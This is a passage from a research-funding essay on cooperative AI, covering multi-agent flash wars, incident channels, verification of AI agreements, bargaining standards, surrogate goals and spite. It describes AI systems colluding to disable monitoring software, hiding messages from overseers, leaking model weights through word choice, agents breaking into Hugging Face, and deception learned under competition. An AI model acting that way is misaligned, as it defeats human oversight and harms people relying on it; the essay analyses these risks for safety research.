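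Even if both governments honour this understanding, it would not prevent two navies' drones from starting a flash war. A person would have approved each patrol, and a drone that returns fire is not launching a major operation. The fighting could become major through a series of small responses, none of which would need approval.

A channel for reporting AI incidents might help more. The US and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, and in September they announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ almost only in what they call the technology. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two governments would also use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation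 and competition* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the governments announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that each government would also have to make its own companies report serious incidents, both would have to agree on a threshold for telling the other, and the channel would probably need technical staff. He suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

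The attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting comes first. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government could truthfully have told Beijing that week that it knew nothing about the attack. A hotline is also slow compared with software. If two automated systems exchanged fire every ten seconds and officials needed ten minutes to reach each other, the systems would exchange fire 60 times before anyone spoke, though the call might still stop the fighting from spreading.

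Talks on autonomous weapons have involved many more countries and moved more slowly. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, so commanders who use them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. But countries have not agreed on specific limits, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

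Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. It met under a convention that has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the outcome. The Red Cross said the outcome fell short of a call by 163 states, made a month earlier at the UN General Assembly, to negotiate an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called the experts' mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding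 treaty remained possible.

A treaty might still do little about escalation between machines. Negotiators focus mainly on whether a person controls a weapon and whether it endangers civilians. Two weapons could each meet such standards and still trigger each other's attacks. The Red Cross's proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons would come closest to addressing this, if countries tested for unpredictability with an opponent's systems present.

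Diplomats and military lawyers are working on AI in war, but they lack some basic research. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. He said this work should be done before such errors cause terrible harm.

### Who pays for the research

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the main funder devoted to this field. It began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures), which gives high priority to preventing s-risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a small staff and mostly supports people elsewhere through research grants, doctoral fellowships, a summer school and competitions. The original commitment would provide $1.5 million a year if spread over ten years.

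The Center on Long-Term Risk is also small and depends on donations. Only one of its two programmes, on safe Pareto improvements, is directly about how agents interact. The other is about malicious personas, which a model can adopt without interacting with another agent.

Two of the organisations most committed to this research exist because of concern about extreme suffering. The research is no less useful to people with other values, but this does affect what their donations would achieve. If donors worried about s-risks will pay for theoretical work on bargaining anyway, an extinction-focused donor who funds the same work may only free those donors' money for something else. The extinction-focused donor would then do better to fund projects that the existing donors have little reason to support. Relying on so few donors is also risky, because much of the work could stop if one of them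 changed their mind.

Public funding has begun. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set aside £50 million for Scaling Trust, a programme to help AI agents securely coordinate, negotiate and check each other's claims. That is more than four times the Cooperative AI Foundation's original endowment. Much of the programme concerns security and cryptography, but it is also relevant to bargaining, where a central question is whether an agent can prove a claim to a stranger. Official guidance like that from Singapore and Australia costs less but may influence more companies.

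Companies do some of this research, such as the experimental markets at Microsoft and Anthropic, for commercial reasons. The attack on Hugging Face gave AI developers a much stronger motive to learn what large groups of their agents might do together. A company has less reason to study how its agents would treat a competitor's agents, and still less to publish an experiment in which its agents took advantage of customers.

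These sums are small compared with regulators' budgets. The SEC spends about $2 billion a year and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division more than $200 million. If just 1% of the SEC's budget went to automated trading, that would be about $20 million a year, more than the Cooperative AI Foundation's original endowment. But regulators spend most of their money on supervision and lawsuits, and an agency that supervises current automated traders will not necessarily study what future ones could do.

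### Where a gap remains

Flash crashes on the main exchanges are the least neglected of the present harms. Regulators have money, data and tested rules, and exchanges can cancel trades. A private donor trying to reduce losses from these crashes would probably add little.

Work on overcharging by pricing software is also well staffed, but here the authorities lack powers and evidence more than money. Outside Germany and a few other places, they can do little about programs that independently keep prices high. They also have no standard way to test whether a program would do so. A small grant could be valuable if it produced a test that a large agency then used, because the agency would pay to apply it to thousands of companies.

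Agents that work across several sectors are harder to assign to a single regulator. Suppose several airlines use agents that buy fuel contracts and also set fares. When fuel prices rise, each agent might buy more contracts to protect its airline, which would raise prices further, and then raise its fares in step with the others. One US regulator oversees the fuel contracts, and others deal with fares. Each airline could be following every rule, and no regulator would see the whole sequence unless the agencies combined their data.

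Existing institutions cover bargaining between agents even less. Most American states have laws that let software make a binding contract even if nobody reviewed its terms, so courts can handle agreements that agents reach. But if the agents fail to agree, there is no contract to enforce. Consumer authorities pursue deception and competition authorities pursue cartels, but no agency is responsible for counting sales that should have happened and did not. Missed deals have done little harm so far, so research on them is less neglected, relative to the size of the problem, than its small budget suggests.

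The gap is much wider for bargaining between advanced AI systems. No regulator is responsible for it, companies cannot yet sell products that depend on it, and much of the dedicated money comes from donors who share an uncommon set of values. If the problem is as serious as the Center on Long-Term Risk believes, it is badly neglected. But low funding is also consistent with a sceptic's view that funders have looked at the evidence, found that it barely concerns advanced AI, and sensibly spent their money elsewhere.

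The history of these laws is a reason not to wait for regulators to take over. US exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares about five weeks after the flash crash, and New York passed its rent law after years of complaints about software. Regulators usually act after the harm is visible. This works well when a market recovers the same afternoon or a court can order compensation, but it would not work for a war or an irreversible agreement between powerful AI systems.

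## Research directions that hold up without suffering-focused ethics

Four kinds of research have good support even from people who give suffering no special weight: testing models in groups, building infrastructure for agents, finding ways to verify agreements and make promises believable, and setting shared standards for choosing among acceptable deals.

### Testing models in groups

Developers mostly test one model at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that such tests cannot predict hazards like collusion or errors that spread from agent to agent. If each patrol drone in the flash-war example responded to an attack with 20% more force, a test of one drone would record a fairly mild response. Two drones responding to each other would exceed ten times the original force after 13 responses.

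In a group test, testers give several models a shared task and compare the result with the best possible one. They then change one condition at a time, for example adding a deadline, opening a private channel or replacing copies of one model with models from other developers. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) proposed a measure for mixed groups called the cross-play score, which is roughly the average performance of agents from separate training runs. Ten models can form 45 different pairs, or 715 groups of four if a group can include copies, so testers would have to choose a sample of groups.

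*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested ten copies of a model working together for 20 rounds on a task where they lost nothing by helping each other. Groups using OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible score, while groups using o3, a more capable model, reached 17%. Across eight models, general ability did not predict how well a group did, though eight models are too few to rule out even a strong relationship. The groups failed in different ways. For example, GPT-5-mini agents understood when to submit their work but had a response rate of only 45%, which suggests that they withheld information from the others.

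Other group tests help show where models are weak. In *AgentWorld* (2026), four models succeeded at 50–100% of survival tasks, but only 0–50% of coordination tasks and 8–46% of trading tasks. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages but came third overall. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether competing agents accept secret tools that would give them an unfair advantage, with placebo controls. This measures willingness to collude more directly than prices do.

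Present harms are the best reason to test AI agents together, because overcharging, joint break-ins and missed deals all depend on how agents interact. The idea is already fairly mainstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists adversarial testing of several agents together among the priorities for AI agents in the economy. Group tests could also show whether AI military advisers built on different models push each other towards war, although a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently in a real crisis.

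### Identity, records and automatic pauses

Someone harmed by an AI agent needs to know who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes three tools for this. Identity binding links an agent's actions to a person or company, certification gives assurance about how the agent behaves, and an agent ID carries such information about one running copy of the agent. The identity need not be public. Similarly, the police can use a car's number plate to find its owner, but passers-by usually cannot.

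Suppose a customer allows an agent to pay bills of up to 500 a month. The bank checks the agent's ID and limit, records each payment, and stops the agent if it tries to spend more. If money goes missing, the records help show whether the customer, the agent's developer or the bank made the mistake. Without such a system, banks cannot tell what a customer has authorised. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts.

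Records also make it easier to hold owners liable, which gives them a reason to prevent harm. An owner who faces a 1% chance of paying 100,000 in damages has reason to spend up to 1,000 to remove that risk. But *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating authority to them.

Research on agent identity has produced more designs than field results. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "legal interlock" that checks each of an agent's actions against its legal authority and blocks any that are unauthorised. The design protects only against registered agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials they had found, so IDs would have done little to stop them unless Hugging Face's servers had refused all unregistered software.

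The evidence for automatic pauses is better, because one helped end the E-mini crash in 2010. Whether anyone can pause a group of agents depends on who governs them. Guidance from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources distinguishes three settings. A company that controls every agent can pause them all, and companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules for pausing them. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so a pause would need shared infrastructure that mostly does not exist.

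Present harms are a strong reason to research infrastructure. The danger of war adds some further support, since trusted records could help prove that an attack was accidental.

### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Governments are unlikely to limit their AI projects if they suspect their rivals of cheating, but they do not want rivals inspecting their models and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that a country's declared use of AI chips follows the rules and checking that it is not using large numbers of chips in secret. The paper describes six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little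 preparation, though a state might get round them by using loyal staff. The chip features, taps and sensors need much more research before anyone could rely on them.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a way to check a data centre without reading its traffic. It uses hashing, which turns data into a short code. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains, only the original data would produce that code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. If country A wanted to check a data centre in country B, the process would be:

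1. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world compute hashes of the data that passes. A receives only the hashes, and B keeps the data.
2. Later, A picks some of the hashes at random, and B sends the matching data to a secure facility. If B has altered its records, they no longer match the hashes.
3. The facility repeats the declared computation, checks that the output is the same and that the work followed the agreement, and tells A the result without showing it the data.

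Neither country has to trust the other's equipment. Optical splitters give B a copy of everything A receives, so B can confirm that only hashes get through. When the device needs a random number, each country commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

If a fraction p of B's records are false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

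If 0.1% of B's records are false, 3,200 checks give A a 96% chance of catching B, however much traffic there is. If only 0.01% are false, the chance falls to 27%, and A would need about ten times as many checks to bring it back to 96%.

B could also hide information in its models' answers by choosing between equally plausible words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one) could escape detection. In a data centre with 200,000 chips at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable computation would prevent much of this leakage, and DeepSeek has published software for it.

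The device cannot find a secret data centre, and it would fail if B had another way to get data out of the building. Nobody has built it yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A modest grant could therefore pay for a test of whether the idea works.

The strongest argument for this kind of verification is the danger of great-power war. It could confirm that B is keeping to a limit without revealing a lead that might frighten A into attacking. But Baker and colleagues warn that it is hard to find technical rules that achieve a policy's aim. Even if B kept to a limit on the size of training runs, it might still gain a decisive lead.

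B also needs a reason to keep its promise. In the earlier example of preventive war, B would gain 30 by abandoning the 160–40 split once it became stronger. B would no longer gain by doing this if it automatically lost a deposit of more than 30. Two companies could leave such a deposit with a neutral party, but no neutral party could be sure of keeping a nuclear power's deposit. Between states, limits that stop B from becoming so strong are therefore more promising. Hammond and colleagues also suggest restricting the commitments that agents can make, to limit credible threats.

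Similar verification methods have commercial uses. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how customers of a proprietary AI service could repeat parts of its work inside secure hardware to check that the provider did what it claimed. Present harms are therefore some reason to research verification, though ordinary audits and contracts may often be enough.

### Standards for choosing among agreements

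Standards of fairness can clash in business deals as they did in the concert game. Suppose the agents of two companies can sign one of three contracts, and neither company gains anything if they sign none.

| Contract | First company's gain | Second company's gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 2 | 17 | 30 |
| Y | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| Z | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 |

An agent that wants the largest total gain will choose X. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) describes two other standards. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal, and selects Y. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller gain and selects Z. Agents that insist on different standards will not reach a deal.

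Developers could avoid this by agreeing on a standard before they release their agents. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash solution as its benchmark and cites in its favour the result that rational agents converge on it when they take turns making offers.

However, the Nash solution can reward threats because it depends on what happens without a deal. If a buyer and a seller have 20 to divide and lose nothing by walking away, each gets 10. If the seller can credibly threaten to make the buyer lose 6 unless they agree, the Nash solution gives the seller 13 and the buyer 7. A good standard should therefore measure gains from what each side would have if the other simply walked away.

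Agents also need to agree on the situation they are in. Under CLR's proposal, collaborative game specification, they first build a shared model of their options, their payoffs and what each might know, then apply a standard to that model. CLR acknowledges that this does not by itself prevent incompatible commitments, but it gives developers something specific to coordinate on.

Current agents are far from following any such standard. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks and found that they reached agreements easily, but that the agreements were seldom good. Claude came close to the largest possible joint gain 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. Each model reached deals that were both close to that maximum and fairly divided only about 8% of the time. These rates do not measure how much value was lost in the other deals, some of which may have fallen just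 short.

Different kinds of bargainer follow different rules. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that use probability theory to maximise their gains. The programs often rejected offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and language models accepted most offers. If total gains were similar, researchers who measured only those totals might wrongly conclude that the bargainers followed the same rules.

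Training alone may not be enough to establish a standard. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews evidence that training agents to maximise reward makes their deals less equal, and concludes that software should enforce fairness while agents negotiate. But such software needs to know what each side wants, and both sides have reason to lie. In the earlier bicycle sale, any price from 80 to 100 suited both sides. If the buyer's agent reports a maximum of 90 and the seller's agent reports a minimum of 95, the software will find no deal. As Hammond and colleagues note, economists have proved that private information can make it impossible to guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens.

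A shared standard would reduce missed deals but not eliminate them. The best reason to develop one is that advanced agents with incompatible standards might permanently waste resources, which would make the future less valuable.

### How the three grounds compare

The ratings are judgements about how relevant each direction is, not estimates of how much good a grant would do.

| Direction | Present harms | Great-power war | Loss of future value |
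|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models in groups | Strong: tests can reveal overcharging and joint break-ins before release | Moderate: tests can show whether AI advisers escalate, but leaders still decide | Moderate: tests can track whether better models waste less, but future models may recognise them |
| Infrastructure for agents | Strong: victims can trace agents, and operators can stop them | Moderate: records can help to prove an accident, but no authority can pause two militaries | Weak: very capable systems might evade it |
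| Verification and commitment | Moderate: customers can check providers, but audits and contracts already help | Strong: proof that a rival is keeping to a limit removes a reason to attack | Strong: lasting agreements need some way to stop each side from breaking them |
| Bargaining standards | Weak: most missed deals cost little | Weak: people still negotiate for governments | Strong: incompatible standards could cause permanent waste |

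### Could this research help AI systems collude?

Better cooperation between AI systems could make it easier for them to act together against people. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) raises this danger, noting that reputation systems on the dark web help criminals cooperate and that research on cooperation might also improve skills such as deception. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that AI systems will have reason to collude at humans' expense whenever this helps them reach their goals. It considers copies of one system especially likely to collude, because they may share goals.

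Mistrust between AI systems can protect people. Suppose two systems could work together to disable their monitoring software. Each gains 10 if the plot succeeds and loses 100 if the other reports it. Joining is worthwhile only for a system that is at least 91% sure that the other won't report it. A commitment device that raised this confidence from 60% to 99% would therefore make the plot worthwhile. *Proof of Collusion*, an informal note whose author admits that its arguments are not watertight, raises the same worry about cryptographic proofs.

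One reply is that cooperating AI systems could also rein in one that seeks power, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests. This would help if most systems were trustworthy and their faults were independent, but copies of one model could all share the same fault. Even trustworthy systems might act too late. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI that secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus before releasing it.

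Supporters could also say that research on making AI systems cooperate adds little danger, because capable systems will learn to cooperate without it. In that case, the research also adds little benefit.

A better reply is to favour methods that work only when humans can inspect them. In the example, suppose the commitment device also sends its records to human overseers, who catch half of all plots, and each system loses 100 if caught. Even a system that is 99% confident in its partner then has only about a 50% chance of success, and the plot is no longer worthwhile. Identity systems can follow the same principle by revealing an agent's owner to auditors but not to competitors.

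Inspection protects people only while the systems cannot remove it. If the systems could copy the commitment device without its reporting function, their confidence would return to 99% and the plot would be worthwhile again. They might also hide messages in innocent-looking records. The essay *defense favoured coordination design sketches* recommends choosing versions of coordination technology that favour defenders, but does not yet identify those versions with confidence.

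Researchers can also study how to break up collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts methods from human institutions, such as penalties, audits and leniency for cartel members who confess. For example, developers could reward an agent for reporting a plot. *Institutional AI* lists several obstacles, including that it is hard to decide which agent is responsible, that agents can change identity, and that the boundary between collusion and useful cooperation is unclear. A summary of Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1* adds that anti-collusion tools could disrupt cooperation that people want or increase surveillance.

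These replies are strongest for group tests and for agent infrastructure that humans control, since both can expose collusion. They also work fairly well for verification between governments, because people on each side decide what to check and how to respond. They are weakest for private commitments between AI systems and for bargaining standards, which could help colluding systems divide what they gain. Before publishing a new commitment method, researchers should test whether agents can use it without human inspection. If they can, the inspection is not a reliable safeguard, and the method may be too dangerous to release.

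## Research directions that lose most of their support

Some AI conflict research aims to make conflict less severe without making it less frequent. People with suffering-focused views value this highly because they fear threats being carried out more than almost anything else. People who worry more about fraud, war or extinction would usually rather prevent the conflict or keep AI systems under human control.

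### Diverting a threat onto something harmless

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent's owner really cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives the example of preventing anyone from pressing a certain harmless button. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

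Suppose an AI system threatens to destroy a company's records unless the company's own agent pays it 10. Carrying out the threat would cost the threatener 1 and the company 100. The company therefore designs its agent to care about the button as much as it cares about the records. Pressing the button also costs the threatener 1, but it costs the company only 1. If the agent gives in to half of all threats, the averages are:

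| | Threat against the records | Threat against the button |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 |
| Company's loss | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |

The threatener loses nothing by switching to the button, and the company's loss falls by nine tenths. But the threatener will treat the two threats alike only if:

- the company's agent is as likely to pay to protect the button as to protect the records, whatever the demand;
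- the threatener can verify this;
- both threats are equally believable and cost the threatener the same to carry out;
- the threatener does not want to hurt the company for its own sake.

The condition about paying is hard to meet, because the agent must sometimes pay 10 to protect a button that hardly matters to the company. If the threatener suspects the agent would pay only 48% of the time, threatening the button is worth only 4.28, so it will threaten the records instead. To compensate threateners for this risk, CLR suggests making the harmless threat cheaper to carry out. If pressing the button cost the threatener 0.5, threatening it would be worth 4.54, slightly more than threatening the records.

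### Improving a game without predicting how it will end

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) studied games that people have representatives play for them. The people can agree to limit their representatives' options and change what the representatives try to achieve. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether such instructions can make everyone better off even if nobody knows how the representatives will play.

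*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Ann and Ben each choose to dare or swerve. Ben can also concede, which gives Ann 8 and Ben 0, but he never would, because swerving is always better for him. They sign a binding agreement to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of acting, and the agreement then sets their payoffs.

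| Choices | Original payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Ann dares, Ben swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Ann swerves, Ben dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so whichever choice was better before is still better. Ann and Ben should therefore write down what they would otherwise have done. If only Ann writes "dare", Ben concedes and Ann pays him 3. If both write it, a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of colliding, and otherwise both swerve.

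An ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, could fail. If Ann and Ben each expect the other to back down, each expects to get 5 without the coin and only 3 with it. The agreement avoids this problem because it leaves neither worse off in any outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested randomly generated games and found that letting players pay each other made such improvements substantially more common and larger.

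*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) develops another method, renegotiation. The agents bargain as they otherwise would. If they fail to agree, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. In CLR's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. The first demands half the influence. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. With renegotiation, both still try to seize control, but the second doesn't set off the device. Agents could also agree to simulate a war and honour the result.

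### Why agents might refuse

A safe Pareto improvement can make agents demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. A company that loses 1 instead of 100 when a threatener carries out a threat may refuse more often. The threatener would then do better by threatening the records. An agent may therefore have to show that it demands no more than it would have if the other side had refused to take part. The agents could also insist on different improvements, which would bring back the bargaining problem they were trying to solve.

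DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. One assumption is that agents can check how another agent's program would have responded to programs it never met. Another is that they don't expect agents who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do. CLR treats both assumptions as open to question. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange.

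CLR expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help. CLR studies them because early AI systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid its system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The case for preventing this mistake depends heavily on values, because someone focused on extinction would already have lost almost everything they wanted to protect by the time the rule caused trouble.

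### Threats between states and the rules of markets

Threats between states provide the strongest case for keeping this research without relying on suffering-focused ethics. An agreement that replaced a nuclear exchange with something harmless would be very valuable on any moral view. CLR cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a partial precedent. A simulated war could serve the same purpose.

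But the loser of a simulated war still has an army and may prefer to fight, like the loser of the draw in the earlier territorial example. A government also can't install a surrogate goal in its generals or voters. Safe Pareto improvements would become more useful if governments let AI systems make agreements that neither side could break. Until then, ways to verify and enforce ordinary agreements would do more to prevent war.

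Some of the work could be useful sooner. CLR plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. A model that does this is dangerous as an adviser in a military crisis or a business negotiation, even if its users don't hold suffering-focused views.

The mathematics may also help people who set rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes someone deciding whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or simply receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how Chicken would end, but for some other pairs of games, the theory can show that one is better without predicting how either will end. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could compare possible rules this way, but would have to count everyone affected, because a change that benefits two petrol stations may harm drivers.

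### How training might produce spite

Surrogate goals fail against a threatener that enjoys the harm, which is one reason CLR has studied spite. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it wants, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The definition covers agents that want revenge or hate a particular group, but not an agent that punishes cheating only to deter it.

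Training could produce spite in several ways. Opponents may give in to an agent they believe would accept heavy losses to hurt them, so a spiteful agent can score well. An agent that learns from human examples may copy people who retaliate when it does them no good. Spite can also come from punishments that agents never have to use. If the threat of endless punishment keeps every agent honest during training, no agent carries it out, so training never makes the punishment less harsh.

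Rankings are a more direct cause of spite. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a player who can secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without gaining any. A player who only wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants to finish above the opponent does, even if it means losing a few points. The foundation proposes splitting the players into two groups so that players don't face the opponents they are ranked against.

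### What the experiments show

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have found plenty of harmful behaviour, but little of it is clearly spite. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model sees how someone has divided 30 points with another player. It can then give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The paper concludes that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. This resembles vengefulness, but people also pay to punish unfairness, and such punishment can help a group cooperate.

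Research on the punishment of generous players is harder to defend. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested small models in a game where players contribute to a shared fund and can pay to punish one another. With punishment allowed, people's last-round contributions rose by about 12 tokens, while the models' fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tended to punish larger contributors more heavily. However, they targeted the most conspicuous contributor from the start, regardless of earlier play, which looks more like a reflex than an attempt to harm. The tendency was also weaker in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, though larger models might behave differently.

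Competition can make models more harmful without making them spiteful. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over audiences, such as by selling products and writing social media posts. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten cases. One training method raised misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches by 57%, and another raised disinformation in its social media posts by 189%. These models harmed their audiences because deception helped them win, so a developer could reduce the harm by no longer rewarding deception. A spiteful model might keep causing harm even when it gained nothing.

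To identify spite, researchers need to give a model a chance to hurt another player when this brings no reward, deters nobody and corrects no unfairness. They should then repeat the test in unfamiliar settings. *neuralFOMO* (2025) takes a step in this direction by testing for envy-like behaviour when another model is doing better. CLR has investigated whether training on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss makes models spiteful in general, but said in its 2025 review that this work was unpublished.

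### Malicious behaviour in deployed models

Research on spite keeps more of its support than research on surrogate goals, because people already use models that might behave maliciously. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat briefly threatened its users. CLR helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more broadly. It also led work on inoculation prompting, which tries to prevent this by asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked.

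*A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) presents persona research as work on how models generalise from their training, especially when overseers fail to notice bad behaviour. It argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. This is plausible because a model that turns malicious after ordinary training is hard to control, whatever it does next.

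OpenAI and Anthropic have studied emergent misalignment, so a donor with no special concern for suffering may add little by funding more of this work. Such a donor would also choose different traits to study. CLR says in its *Model Persona Research Agenda* that it emphasises spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness because it is concerned about s-risks. A donor worried about present harms would probably start with deception, and one worried about extinction would probably start with the pursuit of power.

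### Cooperating with agents that nobody can contact

CLR has also studied cooperation between agents that can never communicate. The universe may contain many civilisations too far apart to exchange a signal. If some of them reason as we do, our decision to promote their values is evidence that they will promote ours, although it does not cause them to. CLR calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

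Suppose each of two such civilisations can fund either a project worth 1 to itself and nothing to the other, or a project worth 0.8 to both. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma between agents built on the same model, cooperating is better if the two are likely enough to choose alike, which here means with a probability q above 5/8. The objection that neither choice causes the other applies here too.

This argument does not depend on suffering-focused ethics. In its *Center on Long Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* (2023), CLR said that, if the argument is right, it is much more important that even aligned AI systems cooperate well with agents that have different values. But the argument has no bearing on fraud or war between states. To rely on it, people who want to protect the future's value would have to accept a disputed theory of rational choice, and nobody can measure q or observe whether the other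 civilisation cooperated.

The best reason to keep some of this research is to avoid irreversible mistakes. An advanced AI system might commit much of humanity's resources to a bargain with civilisations it has only imagined. In 2025 CLR prepared guidance for colleagues on avoiding high-stakes mistakes in these bargains. Almost anyone who cares about the future would want a system to wait before making such a bargain, but a general rule against hasty commitments might be enough to ensure that.

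### Limiting conflict after alignment has failed

Different values make the largest difference to work on AI systems that have already escaped human control. Suppose there are three possible futures, with these illustrative values:

| Future | Extinction-focused value | Suffering-focused value |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 100 |
| AI takeover | 0 | 0 |
| AI takeover with executed threats | −1 | −1,000 |

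Research on conflict after a takeover might move one percentage point of probability from the worst future to a plain takeover. This gains 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 on the extinction-focused count and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 on the suffering-focused one. Alignment research might move one percentage point from a plain takeover to the good future, which gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 on both counts.

On the extinction-focused count, moving a point of probability through alignment research is worth 100 times as much as moving one through conflict research. Someone focused on extinction should therefore choose conflict research only if it can move more than 100 times as much probability for the same money. On the suffering-focused count, conflict research is worth 10 times as much per point as alignment research. The two kinds of research are worth the same per point only if the worst future has a value of −100.

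There is no good evidence that developers can limit conflict after alignment has failed. CLR acknowledges that this may be harder than preventing the failure. Developers would have to influence the goals of a system whose goals they had failed to control. Macé and colleagues describe two ways this might still work, though they are not confident in either. If tendencies from early training become fixed as a system's final goals, developers could try to remove spiteful tendencies early, but they would need to predict which tendencies will form and what goals they will become. If the order of training matters little, a less competitive reward could help, provided that the system adopts the goal behind the reward and does not just pretend to.

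Reasons that do not depend on suffering-focused ethics still favour some of this work because a few of the changes could take little effort. Scoring each agent on its own results instead of ranking it against others might take a developer almost no work, and it would also give commercial agents less reason to harm one another. Someone with no special concern for suffering could support that change without funding a research programme on what happens after a takeover.

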